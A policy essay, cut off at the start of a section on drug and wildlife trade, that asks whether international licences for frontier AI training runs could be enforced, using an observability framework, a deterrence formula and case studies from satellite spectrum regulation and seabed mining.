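# Observability as a Condition for International Licensing of Frontier AI Training

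## What a licensing body must be able to see

A licence is permission that the law requires a person or company to hold before doing something. An international licence is one issued by a body that serves many states, or one whose terms that body sets. Several proposals would require licences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, distinguishes a deployment licence, which a company would need before releasing a model widely, from a development licence, which it would need before training one. The argument for a development licence is that someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Such a licence could require good security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. An opinion piece on AI share offerings, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until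 Congress Acts*, argues more generally for requiring permission first, on the grounds that liability and insurance depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe.

No international licence for frontier AI training exists. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) observed that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that there is no multilateral arrangement for evaluating training runs. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for an international organization able to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global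 oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

Other plans deal with finished models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models in the 30 days before release. Releases are easier to police than training, because a company can hardly hide a model it sells to the public but can try to hide one it is still training.

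### Four parts of observability

A licence costs its holder something: security measures, paperwork, delay and the risk of a refusal. An operator who skips it saves all of that, so going without has to carry an expected cost of its own, and outsiders can only impose that cost if they notice. Observability is how far they can, and it has four parts:

- Detection: outsiders notice that an activity is going on.
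- Identification: they can tell the regulated activity from permitted activity that looks like it.
- Attribution: they can establish which person, company or state is responsible.
- Timeliness: they manage all this before the gain from the unlicensed activity is beyond recall.

An unlicensed taxi passes the first test and fails the second. In most cities anyone may drive a friend to the airport, while carrying strangers for money takes a licence. Everybody on the pavement can see the car, the driver and the passenger in the back. Nobody on the pavement can see whether the passenger is paying. (Attribution would be easy, since the car has a number plate.)

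States have faced the same gap with nuclear facilities. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) quotes a senior US official who wrote in 1967, during the negotiations over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that other states could often locate a nuclear facility on their own but usually could not determine what went on inside without inspection.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sorts the ways of cheating in AI along similar lines. A secret cluster of chips poses a detection problem, while a run split across several firms or countries poses a problem of accounting and attribution, because each piece may look innocent and belong to somebody different. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

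### When compliance pays

Suppose an operator gains G by going unlicensed if nobody notices, and loses L if caught. Let p be the chance of being caught. The expected result of breaking the rule is (1 − p)G − pL, and the result of obeying it is zero. The operator therefore complies when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40, so any chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty falls to 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. Better detection can make up for a weaker penalty, and a larger penalty for weaker detection, but only up to a point. With no penalty, the threshold is 100%, and even certain detection leaves the cheat no worse off than the honest operator. Voluntary instruments have this problem, including the France-led AI safety declaration that Canada joined in late 2026. In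 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law and technology scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that it had no teeth and no regulators to follow up.

The p in the formula is the probability that outsiders succeed at all four parts of observability. Suppose, for illustration, that they detect 90% of unlicensed sites, correctly identify half of those, trace 80% of the identified sites to a responsible party, and do so in time in 70% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives a p of about 25%, right at the threshold in the first example, even though the monitoring system detects 90% of the sites.

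Late detection does not count towards p because the formula assumes that an operator who is caught forfeits the gain, and an operator caught late keeps it. With G = 10 and L = 5, an operator certain to be caught too late still ends up 5 ahead. A late penalty of 30 would deter operators if someone could be sure of collecting it, but it would not recall a model that already exists in several copies.

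The penalty, L, can be small in practice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It imposes reporting duties and does not license training. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If a licence carried the same fines, and a developer stood to gain $100 million by ignoring it but would lose that gain if caught, the probability of detection, p, would have to exceed 99% to deter a first offence. The gain, G, can also be very large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks.

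The condition is crude because it assumes a risk-neutral operator who only weighs gains against losses, and people obey laws for other reasons too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists the prospect of detection and sanction as one reason among several. He guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because of stigma and because investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is, so it still depends on p and L.

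### Distinguishability and integration

In their study of arms control, Vaynman and Volpe examine why some activities are harder to check than others. They describe dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian applications, along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily a technology's military use can be told apart from its civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Distinguishability can be judged by physical characteristics, how far the two development paths overlap, patterns of deployment, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. In the terms used above, low distinguishability is a failure of identification.

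Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have low integration because they do little besides launch satellites and carry warheads, whereas navies and merchants use ships for almost everything they do. High integration makes inspection harder to accept, since an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also learns about the other ships there.

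The two dimensions together define four zones. The authors assigned 24 armament technologies to these zones, some more than once as the technology changed.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **High integration** | Maritime vessels: agreements that states checked with their own intelligence | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006: no agreements |

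Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five cases they place there, only biological weapons produced a treaty, and that treaty has no verification protocol.

A technology can change zones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets, now larger, still launched from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached the SALT agreements.

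The forecast that AI will land in the dead zone is only partly relevant to licensing, because it concerns telling military AI from civilian AI. To enforce a training licence, a licensing body would need to determine whether a computation above a certain size has permission, and a computation's size may leave traces even where its purpose does not. The data set behind the forecast also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it provides no test of controls on the chips themselves.

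### What a frontier training run is

A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. A frontier model's run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips that work in step. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, at the Stargate data center in Texas, according to the philosopher Wesley Holliday in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out such runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is a separate activity called inference, which the same chips can also do.

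The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies, and according to the same paper, 10^26 FLOP has become the standard figure. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives a consistent figure of "tens of thousands of GPUs" (the usual type of AI chip). It also notes that developers can estimate a run's total FLOP beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, so a developer can know whether it needs a licence before it starts training.

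### The argument, and what would refute it

The case against licensing frontier training runs as follows.

1. A licence binds only if others are likely to notice unlicensed activity in time.
2. Existing licensing bodies rely on activities that reveal themselves.
3. Frontier training reveals little.
4. So a licence for frontier training would not bind unless someone first made training visible.

Steps 1 and 3 are enough to yield the conclusion. Step 2 is there as evidence for step 1, from experience with other industries.

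Step 1 would be false if operators had kept to a licence when they had good reason to think nobody would notice a breach. It would also be much weaker if a regulator could withhold something the activity needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point about AI chips, which sellers can keep from a buyer because they are physical objects made through a concentrated supply chain. Since November 2026 the United States has required a national licence for sending advanced chips to large data centers that serve companies based in China and certain other countries, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. If such controls worked perfectly, an unlicensed developer would have nothing to train on, but if some chips get through, the regulator again has to be able to notice breaches, in this case smuggling.

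A body that has successfully licensed an activity with few outward traces would be evidence against step 2. So would violations that stayed hidden for a long time in a conspicuous industry, because they would suggest that licensing there succeeded for some reason other than physical visibility.

Step 3 is the most disputed. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval rules for frontier AI, considers large-scale training without detection "quite difficult", and Daley calls a large run a reasonably visible industrial event. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists detectability first among the properties that make computing power attractive to regulators, but it concedes that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it, which is the taxi problem again. Step 3 is false only if outsiders can detect an undeclared run above the threshold, tell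 it from inference, and name the operator, all before the run ends and with a combined probability above G/(G + L). Besides physical traces, they could rely on reports from the run's staff. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover secret projects.

The answer may also depend on the size of the run. Scher regards a cluster of fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or experiments of around 10^21 FLOP, as effectively undetectable. Runs of 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold, are 100,000 times larger and could still be easy to find. The gap between the threshold and what is undetectable may narrow, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) expects regulators to have to lower their thresholds as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, and identifies finding hidden computing capacity as the task most likely to fail when they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI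 Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if developers keep getting better at spreading training over many sites.

The conclusion fails if step 1 or step 3 fails. Its "unless" clause matters only if states can create the missing visibility on terms they will accept. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong writer David (in Somerville) judges that the technical tools for checking what chips compute are not ready to deploy. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted, finished models from checking that training stays within agreed limits, and considers the second arguably more demanding. The first check could be enough for a ban on training, but a licensing body would also need the second because its licence holders would be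 training models.

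## Satellite transmissions

Radio should be the easiest place to find support for step 2, the claim that existing licensing bodies rely on activities that reveal themselves. The Radio Regulations, a treaty dating from 1906, forbid any private person or company to operate a transmitter without a licence from the responsible government. The treaty sets the terms of these licences, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, administers it. Before a satellite goes into service, its government files the planned frequencies and orbit with the ITU, which publishes them so that other governments can object. Once the ITU has entered them in its master register, later users must avoid interfering with them.

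### How a transmitter gives itself away

A satellite signal has to be strong enough for its intended receiver, so anyone else in the beam with a similar antenna can receive it too. The beam can cover an area hundreds of kilometres wide. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the fact that somebody is sending one. An operator can narrow the beam or lower the power, but only as long as its own receiver still gets a usable signal.

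Two receivers are often enough to locate the source. Suppose the transmitter is at distance d₁ from the first and d₂ from the second. The signal then reaches them with a time difference of

Δt = (d₁ − d₂) / c

where c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. If the signal arrives at the first receiver 10 microseconds later than at the second, the transmitter is 3 km further from the first. Many places on a map fit that description, and together they form a curve.

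Frequency supplies another curve. The received frequency rises when transmitter and receiver approach each other and falls when they move apart (the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren). Two moving receivers, such as satellites, therefore measure slightly different frequencies:

Δf = f (v₁ − v₂) / c

Here f is the transmitted frequency, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds at which the receivers approach the transmitter. The locations consistent with this frequency difference form the second curve, and the transmitter is where the two curves cross.

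The operator of a jammed satellite can use the same method. The jammer aims a dish at that satellite, but some of the signal also reaches a neighbouring one. Both satellites relay the signal to the ground, where the operator compares the two copies.

### Who listens, and what the ITU can do

Governments run monitoring stations, so they can check each other's claims. After Britain complained to the ITU about interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, China monitored the frequency and reported hearing only the BBC. Britain, which had been checking daily since 26 March 2026, detected no interference either, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

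Satellite operators monitor transmissions because their customers complain when a service fails. Russia told the same ITU meeting that interference had affected television and communications channels on its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, and that monitoring had traced the source to Ukraine. In July 2024 Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had complained of satellite interference, which the operators Eutelsat and SES attributed to Russia. Amateurs also monitor satellite transmissions, mostly for pleasure.

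A government that suffers interference can report it to the ITU, which contacts the government responsible for the source. If that fails, the case can go to the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of 12 members that interprets the rules and urges governments to comply. Sometimes the interference stops. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that interference with a French satellite network had ceased by the time the Board met. But Russia did not answer Lithuania's reports of interference with satellite navigation. Italy's neighbours have complained for years about its FM radio stations, and in July 2026 the Board was still asking Italy to stop licensing stations that it had not coordinated with them.

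The Board can also remove an entry from the master register. In July 2026 it removed the entry for BLMIT-1, a Chinese satellite network, after China ignored a request and two reminders to show that the network was still operating. A network loses its international protection when its entry is removed, but the removal does not switch off its transmitters.

### Four satellites without a licence

Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, wanted to connect devices to the internet through very small satellites. Its first four, called SpaceBEEs, were each a quarter of the size of a standard one-unit cubesat, a cube with 10 cm sides. Gizmodo reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, worried that they were too small for the US Space Surveillance Network to track routinely. The FCC refused Swarm's licence application in December 2017, partly over observability by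 radar and telescope.

Swarm launched them anyway, on 12 January 2018, aboard the Indian rocket PSLV-C40. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to put satellites into space without authorization from any government. The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. It then set aside a later approval for Swarm and opened an investigation, which also uncovered unauthorized tests with weather balloons in 2017.

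It is not clear that a radio receiver played any part in the discovery. Attribution was easy because the rocket launch was public and the FCC had already rejected an application that described the satellites and named their owner. The case is therefore better evidence for detection through paperwork than through radio.

Swarm admitted the violations in the settlement, which the FCC released on 20 December 2018 (*In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc*), and agreed to a $900,000 penalty and a five-year compliance plan. It also had to send the FCC reports before launches for three years. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that the penalty was large enough to deter, Via Satellite (2019) reported.

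Nobody could bring Swarm's unauthorized satellites back, so this was late detection, and Swarm kept whatever it had gained from launching early. By the time of the settlement, it had launched three more satellites with FCC approval. Still, the risk of losing future approvals may have mattered more to Swarm than the fine. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* reports that the company wanted a constellation of 100 satellites, for which it needed a regulator still willing to approve its applications. A company that needs only one licence would have less to lose.

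### Starshield

In the autumn of 2025, Scott Tilley, an amateur satellite observer in British Columbia, was resetting some equipment when he accidentally checked the wrong antenna and radio band and found a signal coming from the sky. International rules allocate that band, 2025–2110 MHz, to transmissions from Earth to space and between spacecraft, so satellites should not have been transmitting to Earth in it. Michigan Public's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal* (2025) reports that he recorded a few minutes of the signal and compared it with a catalogue of orbits kept by other amateurs, who track satellites with telescopes. It matched Starshield, a classified network that SpaceX builds for the US government.

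The comparison works because of the Doppler effect. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 km a second. At 2,050 MHz, that raises the received frequency by up to roughly 50 kHz as the satellite approaches and lowers it by up to the same amount as the satellite recedes. The timing and steepness of the change depend on the orbit, so an observer can check which catalogued satellite fits the signal. Tilley's paper, quoted by IFLScience, cites the Doppler pattern and the signal's strength as evidence that the satellites were transmitting directly to Earth.

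Once Tilley knew where to look, he detected signals from 170 Starshield satellites, according to WBHM's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal*. Live Science puts the total number of these satellites at probably more than 200. The exact frequencies changed, and Tilley suspected that the band might have been chosen to hide the satellites' operations, though one person with an antenna was still able to detect them.

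This example has limits. Tilley found the signals by accident, and heise online's *SpaceX's Starshield* noted that outsiders did not know how long the transmissions had been going on. Neither SpaceX nor the National Reconnaissance Office, the US intelligence agency that operates most of the satellites, had commented, and there had been no visible consequences.

It is also unclear whether the transmissions broke any rule. A receiver can show that a signal is in an unexpected band, but not whether a government has approved it, and the ITU's constitution leaves states largely free to use military radio as they choose. Tilley detected the transmissions and attributed them, but could not identify them as a violation, which is also the difficulty with the unlicensed taxi.

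### Starlink terminals in Iran

Starlink is SpaceX's public satellite internet service. Customers connect through small flat terminals, which transmit as well as receive, so each one needs authorization from the country it operates in. Iran has never authorized them. *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026) cites an estimate that 50,000 terminals have been smuggled into the country. Spread evenly, that would be about one for every 33 square kilometres.

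Satellite terminals are hard to find from the ground. A terminal points a narrow beam at the sky, so a nearby monitoring van receives only the weak signal that leaks sideways. The owner can also switch the terminal off, carry it indoors or move it. Iran has repeatedly told the ITU that it cannot locate all the terminals, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. In its early evidence to the Board, in 2023, Iran demonstrated that a terminal inside the country could connect to the internet abroad, which proved that the service was available but did not show where other terminals were.

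The satellite operator is much better placed, because every terminal has to connect to its network. Norway, which filed the Starlink system with the ITU, and the United States argued that checking the location of every terminal was not practicable, but the Board was not persuaded. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* records that users in Iran had received a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system was checking their location. The Board later noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area outside Iran. In January 2026, a headline in Space Intel Report contrasted Uganda, which had got illegal terminals switched off in 24 hours, with Iran, where more than two years of effort had failed.

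The difference between those outcomes can hardly be technical. Norway declined to enforce the Board's decisions on the operator unless the rules explicitly required it, and the United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations, but that the Board had no authority to suspend the system's frequency assignments for this reason. Iran asked for a suspension again at the meeting that ended on 3 July. Neither Norway nor the United States replied, and the Board repeated its March conclusions. It will report the problem to the next World Radiocommunication Conference in October 2027, where governments revise the treaty. Iran has also summoned Norway's ambassador to protest, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*.

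Besides appealing to the ITU, Iran has tried to stop Starlink use itself. During the protests and internet shutdown of January 2026, the terminals were one of the few ways to get news out of the country. Van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran’s Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, reports that the authorities jammed radio signals, interfered with the GPS signals that terminals use, seized equipment and threatened users with up to 10 years in prison. Jamming can disrupt every terminal in an area without the government having to find any of them. An Iranian official claimed in Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* that specialists had disrupted about 80% of Starlink traffic during the unrest and could now identify terminals. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what Iran told the ITU in July, when it was still reporting unauthorized terminals that it could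 not find. The chance of getting caught was low enough that people kept using terminals despite the threat of prison.

### When nobody suffers interference

Radio regulators get unusual help from the victims of interference. An operator with a jammed channel knows something is wrong within hours, already has the equipment to investigate, and has a strong reason to complain. The regulator pays for none of this. Relying on these complaints also fits the purpose of the licence. After the Swarm settlement, the FCC's enforcement chief said that the rules protect other operators from radio interference and collisions (ARRL, *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case*, 2019).

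None of the three incidents above came to light through a complaint of interference. The SpaceBEEs created a risk of collision, but the FCC took about two months to learn of the launch. There had been no public complaints of interference from Starshield, according to Global Network Against Weapons & Nuclear Power in Space's *US spy satellites built by SpaceX send signals in the “wrong direction”*, and its signals were discovered by chance. Iran was an injured party, but the Board treated its complaint as one about missing authorization, not interference. Iran knew that the terminals existed but not where most of them were.

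So radio supports step 2 less firmly than it first appears to. Outsiders quickly notice a transmission that disrupts somebody's service, but take much longer to notice one that is merely unauthorized. An unlicensed training run would usually resemble the merely unauthorized transmission, because it does not stop anyone else's computer from working.

A device that only receives is even harder to detect. Its circuits leak a faint signal that is difficult to pick up except at close range, so from the street a satellite dish with an illegal decoder is hard to tell from any other. Britain has long required households to hold a licence to watch live television, and its enforcement relies heavily on a database of addresses showing which have no licence. This works because nearly every home can be expected to have a television.

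## Seabed mining vessels

A ship that mines the deep seabed is much easier to notice than a radio receiver. It collects polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie 4 to 6 km down, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that is outside every country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), mining there requires a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members. The Authority issues these contracts itself, whereas the ITU only sets terms for licences that governments issue.

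### What a nodule mine looks like

A collector the size of a large truck drives along the seabed and sucks up nodules together with the top layer of mud. A steel pipe more than 4 km long, called a riser, carries the nodules up to a ship. The ship cannot leave while the riser is down, so it moves slowly above the collector, using thrusters to keep its position. Very few ships can do this work. One is the Hidden Gem, a converted drillship 228 m long that The Metals Company used for a trial in 2022.

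Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, openly or in secret. A commercial mine would have to operate for months at a time, with other vessels bringing fuel and crew and taking the nodules away. If it lifted 1.5 million tonnes a year, it would fill a 50,000-tonne cargo ship about every 12 days. Each cargo would need a port, customs papers and a processing plant.

Outsiders can still misread what they see. In the summer of 1974 the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a nodule miner, spent weeks over one spot in the North Pacific while Soviet vessels watched. It was raising part of a sunken Soviet submarine for the CIA. The Soviet crews knew the ship's name but had not identified what it was doing.

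### Transponders and satellite radar

Large ships on international voyages must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while the ship is moving. The system is meant to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick up the broadcasts, and websites publish the positions. A crew can switch the transponder off or make it send a false position.

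Satellite radar can detect ships without their crews' cooperation. The satellite sends microwave pulses towards the sea and records the echoes. A steel ship shows up as a bright spot, even at night and through cloud. Analysts compare the spots with the AIS positions for the same moment, and a spot without a match is a ship that is not broadcasting. Radar gives the ship's rough length but not its name, so analysts have to identify it from other sources, such as port records or its track before it stopped broadcasting.

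In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking data. They found that public tracking systems missed 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Untracked vessels are not necessarily breaking the law, because some do not have to carry AIS and others report their positions only to their own government.

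A mining ship would be harder to hide than a fishing boat because it stays in one place. Suppose each satellite pass has a 50% chance of detecting a ship, independent of the others. A fishing boat that is present for one pass then has a 50% chance of going undetected, while a mining ship that stays for ten passes has a chance of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

But a satellite can detect a vessel only in an area it is imaging. The study covered mostly coastal waters, where radar satellites routinely take images. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is in the middle of the Pacific, so somebody would have to order images of it, which is affordable if they already suspect a particular area.

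### The Metals Company applies to Washington

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has subsidiaries in Nauru (Naoero in recent official documents) and Tonga. Each holds a contract with the International Seabed Authority to explore about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. These contracts allow surveys and tests but not commercial mining. The Authority needs regulations before it can allow commercial mining, and it has been drafting them since 2014.

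In March 2025, shortly before a meeting of the Authority's Council ended, the company announced it would apply for US permits instead. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) recounts.

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining, including in international waters (for background, see EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026)). The company's US subsidiary applied that month for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres.

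On 21 January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a rule that let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company did so the next day and increased the area it was applying for to 65,000 square kilometres, part of which overlaps with its subsidiaries' exploration areas, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). By May, NOAA had found that the application fully complied with US requirements. The agency still had to assess the environmental impact and take public comments, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision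 Next Month* (2026).

The Authority responded with an inquiry. In July 2025 its Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. The official chronology is in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In early 2026 all 21 contractors reported that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. The Authority's technical commission nevertheless singled out two, and in March the Nauru subsidiary received three questions:

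- Had it contributed, directly or indirectly, to the appropriation of any part of the international seabed outside UNCLOS, or did it plan to?
- Had it acted inconsistently with the exclusive rights in its exploration area, or did it plan to?
- Did any of this include sharing exploration data with anyone outside its contract?

The first two concern conduct that was largely public already. The third is about something outsiders cannot easily see.

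The subsidiary asked the commission to explain its procedure and the legal basis for the questions, and in June it took the Authority to the tribunal. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the subsidiary asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and clarify its questions, but they did not suspend the inquiry. The Metals Company celebrated the order in *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), while the International Seabed Authority stressed in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the inquiry remained in effect.

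The inquiry is slower than the US process. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026), dated 24 July, gives the commission until the end of the first part of the Authority's 2027 session to clarify its questions. The contractors then have until the end of the second part, probably in July, to answer. If NOAA decides on the US permit by its expected date, it will do so more than six months before the contractors' deadline.

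### Who may license it

The United States has never joined UNCLOS. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and claims the right to license its own citizens to mine, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Its legal basis is a 1980 US law that Congress meant as an interim arrangement while states negotiated UNCLOS. US delegates told the Council in July 2026 that their framework had strong environmental and transparency standards, and that they had so far announced applications but approved none.

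The company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, also complains that its Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries spent hundreds of millions of dollars relying on the promise of a fair regulatory framework. The Authority's own records lend this some support, since the Council noted in July that every contractor seeking an extension had cited the lack of mining regulations.

The Authority holds that the international seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind, that no state may appropriate them, and that only the Authority may permit mining. In an order that supports part of this position, the tribunal noted that a contractor acquires no independent title to the minerals and may do only what UNCLOS, the Authority's rules and its contract allow. This is awkward for the two subsidiaries that have contracts, but matters less for the US subsidiary, which has none.

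A treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it, so the Authority's claim binds the United States only if the ban on appropriation is customary international law, a rule that states generally follow because they consider it legally binding. Legal 500 writes that unilateral mining "arguably" violates customary law. The Authority's own staff drafted a request for an advisory opinion that would ask the tribunal, among other questions, whether the ban has this status. China suggested asking directly whether a state outside UNCLOS breaks international law by acting alone. The Authority therefore has a stronger case against its own contractors than against the United States.

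### What member states have done

Member states have defended the Authority in words. At the July 2026 meetings they reaffirmed its exclusive mandate, and 46 countries now support a moratorium or pause on seabed mining. Many also complained that applications outside UNCLOS overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Authority's own future mining arm.

Their decisions were more cautious. On 20 July the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, after the company had requested five more years, but said that extensions would not prejudge the inquiry. Later that month members failed to agree on requesting an advisory opinion and postponed the matter until 2027. Some thought the questions were too broad, and others wanted member states to draft them.

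Individual states could also act against companies under their control. Greenpeace International was still calling for this in July 2026, naming Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company that has agreed to supply the ship and equipment. It also pointed out that Nauru would receive payments from the subsidiary if the US mining went ahead. As the subsidiary's sponsor, Nauru is responsible for making sure it obeys international law, but it would profit from the activity the Authority is investigating. According to PINA, Nauru's government described the tribunal's order as a decision in the subsidiary's favour.

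All four parts of observability were in place here long before any mining. The company announced its plans, named the area and applied under its own name, yet the Authority could not make it stop. The dispute is over who may license the activity, and better monitoring would not settle it. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is near 100%, but there is no agreed penalty. Observability is therefore not sufficient to make a licence binding. It may still be necessary, and step 1 of the argument requires no more than that. This case cannot test whether it is necessary, because nothing was hidden.

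Early notice gave opponents time to act. On 30 September 2026, two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of one of the company's exploration applications. They allege that the agency did not publish the relevant documents, including studies of the environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

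### Damage on the seabed

Those effects are hard to see even when the operator has a valid licence. Radar cannot penetrate seawater to any useful depth, and AIS gives the ship's position, not the collector's. Neither shows how deeply the collector cuts into the mud, how far the sediment cloud drifts or how many animals die. Underwater vehicles can photograph the tracks, but measuring the loss of small animals requires mud samples from the site before and after mining, and from similar unmined areas.

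Nodule mining would clear large areas of seabed. The Metals Company estimates that one tract it has applied to explore holds 1.02 billion tons of nodules in 122,000 square kilometres, or about 8,400 tons per square kilometre. At that density, a miner lifting 1.5 million tons a year would clear roughly 180 square kilometres annually, though it would start with richer patches. By comparison, a standard sampling box covers a quarter of a square metre.

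The Authority gets most of its data from the companies it regulates. The Council noted in July 2026 that some had withheld data, saying it was confidential, covered by intellectual property rights or awaiting publication. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, an observer at the meeting, warned that contractors' uneven sampling could leave considerable gaps in the record of conditions before mining. Without that record, nobody can reliably separate mining damage from natural change. The Metals Company submitted data collected between 2013 and 2022 to the Authority's open database in April 2026.

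The Authority is also still setting limits on harm such as toxicity, cloudy water and noise, and Brazil told the Council that the science was insufficient for some of them. African states want standards for inspections and remote electronic monitoring before anyone applies to mine. The Council is discussing whistleblower protection, which could be more useful here than satellites because the crew can see what the collector's instruments are recording.

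## Drugs and wildlife crossing borders

Regulators of the drug and wildlife trades do much of their checking at ports. Both trades are partly legal, since hospitals import morphine and pet dealers import snakes. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires government permission for each international shipment of opiates, cocaine and other listed drugs. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) does the same for about 40,000 species of animals and plants. National authorities issue the permits on terms that the treaties set, as they do for radio.

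### Matching documents to goods

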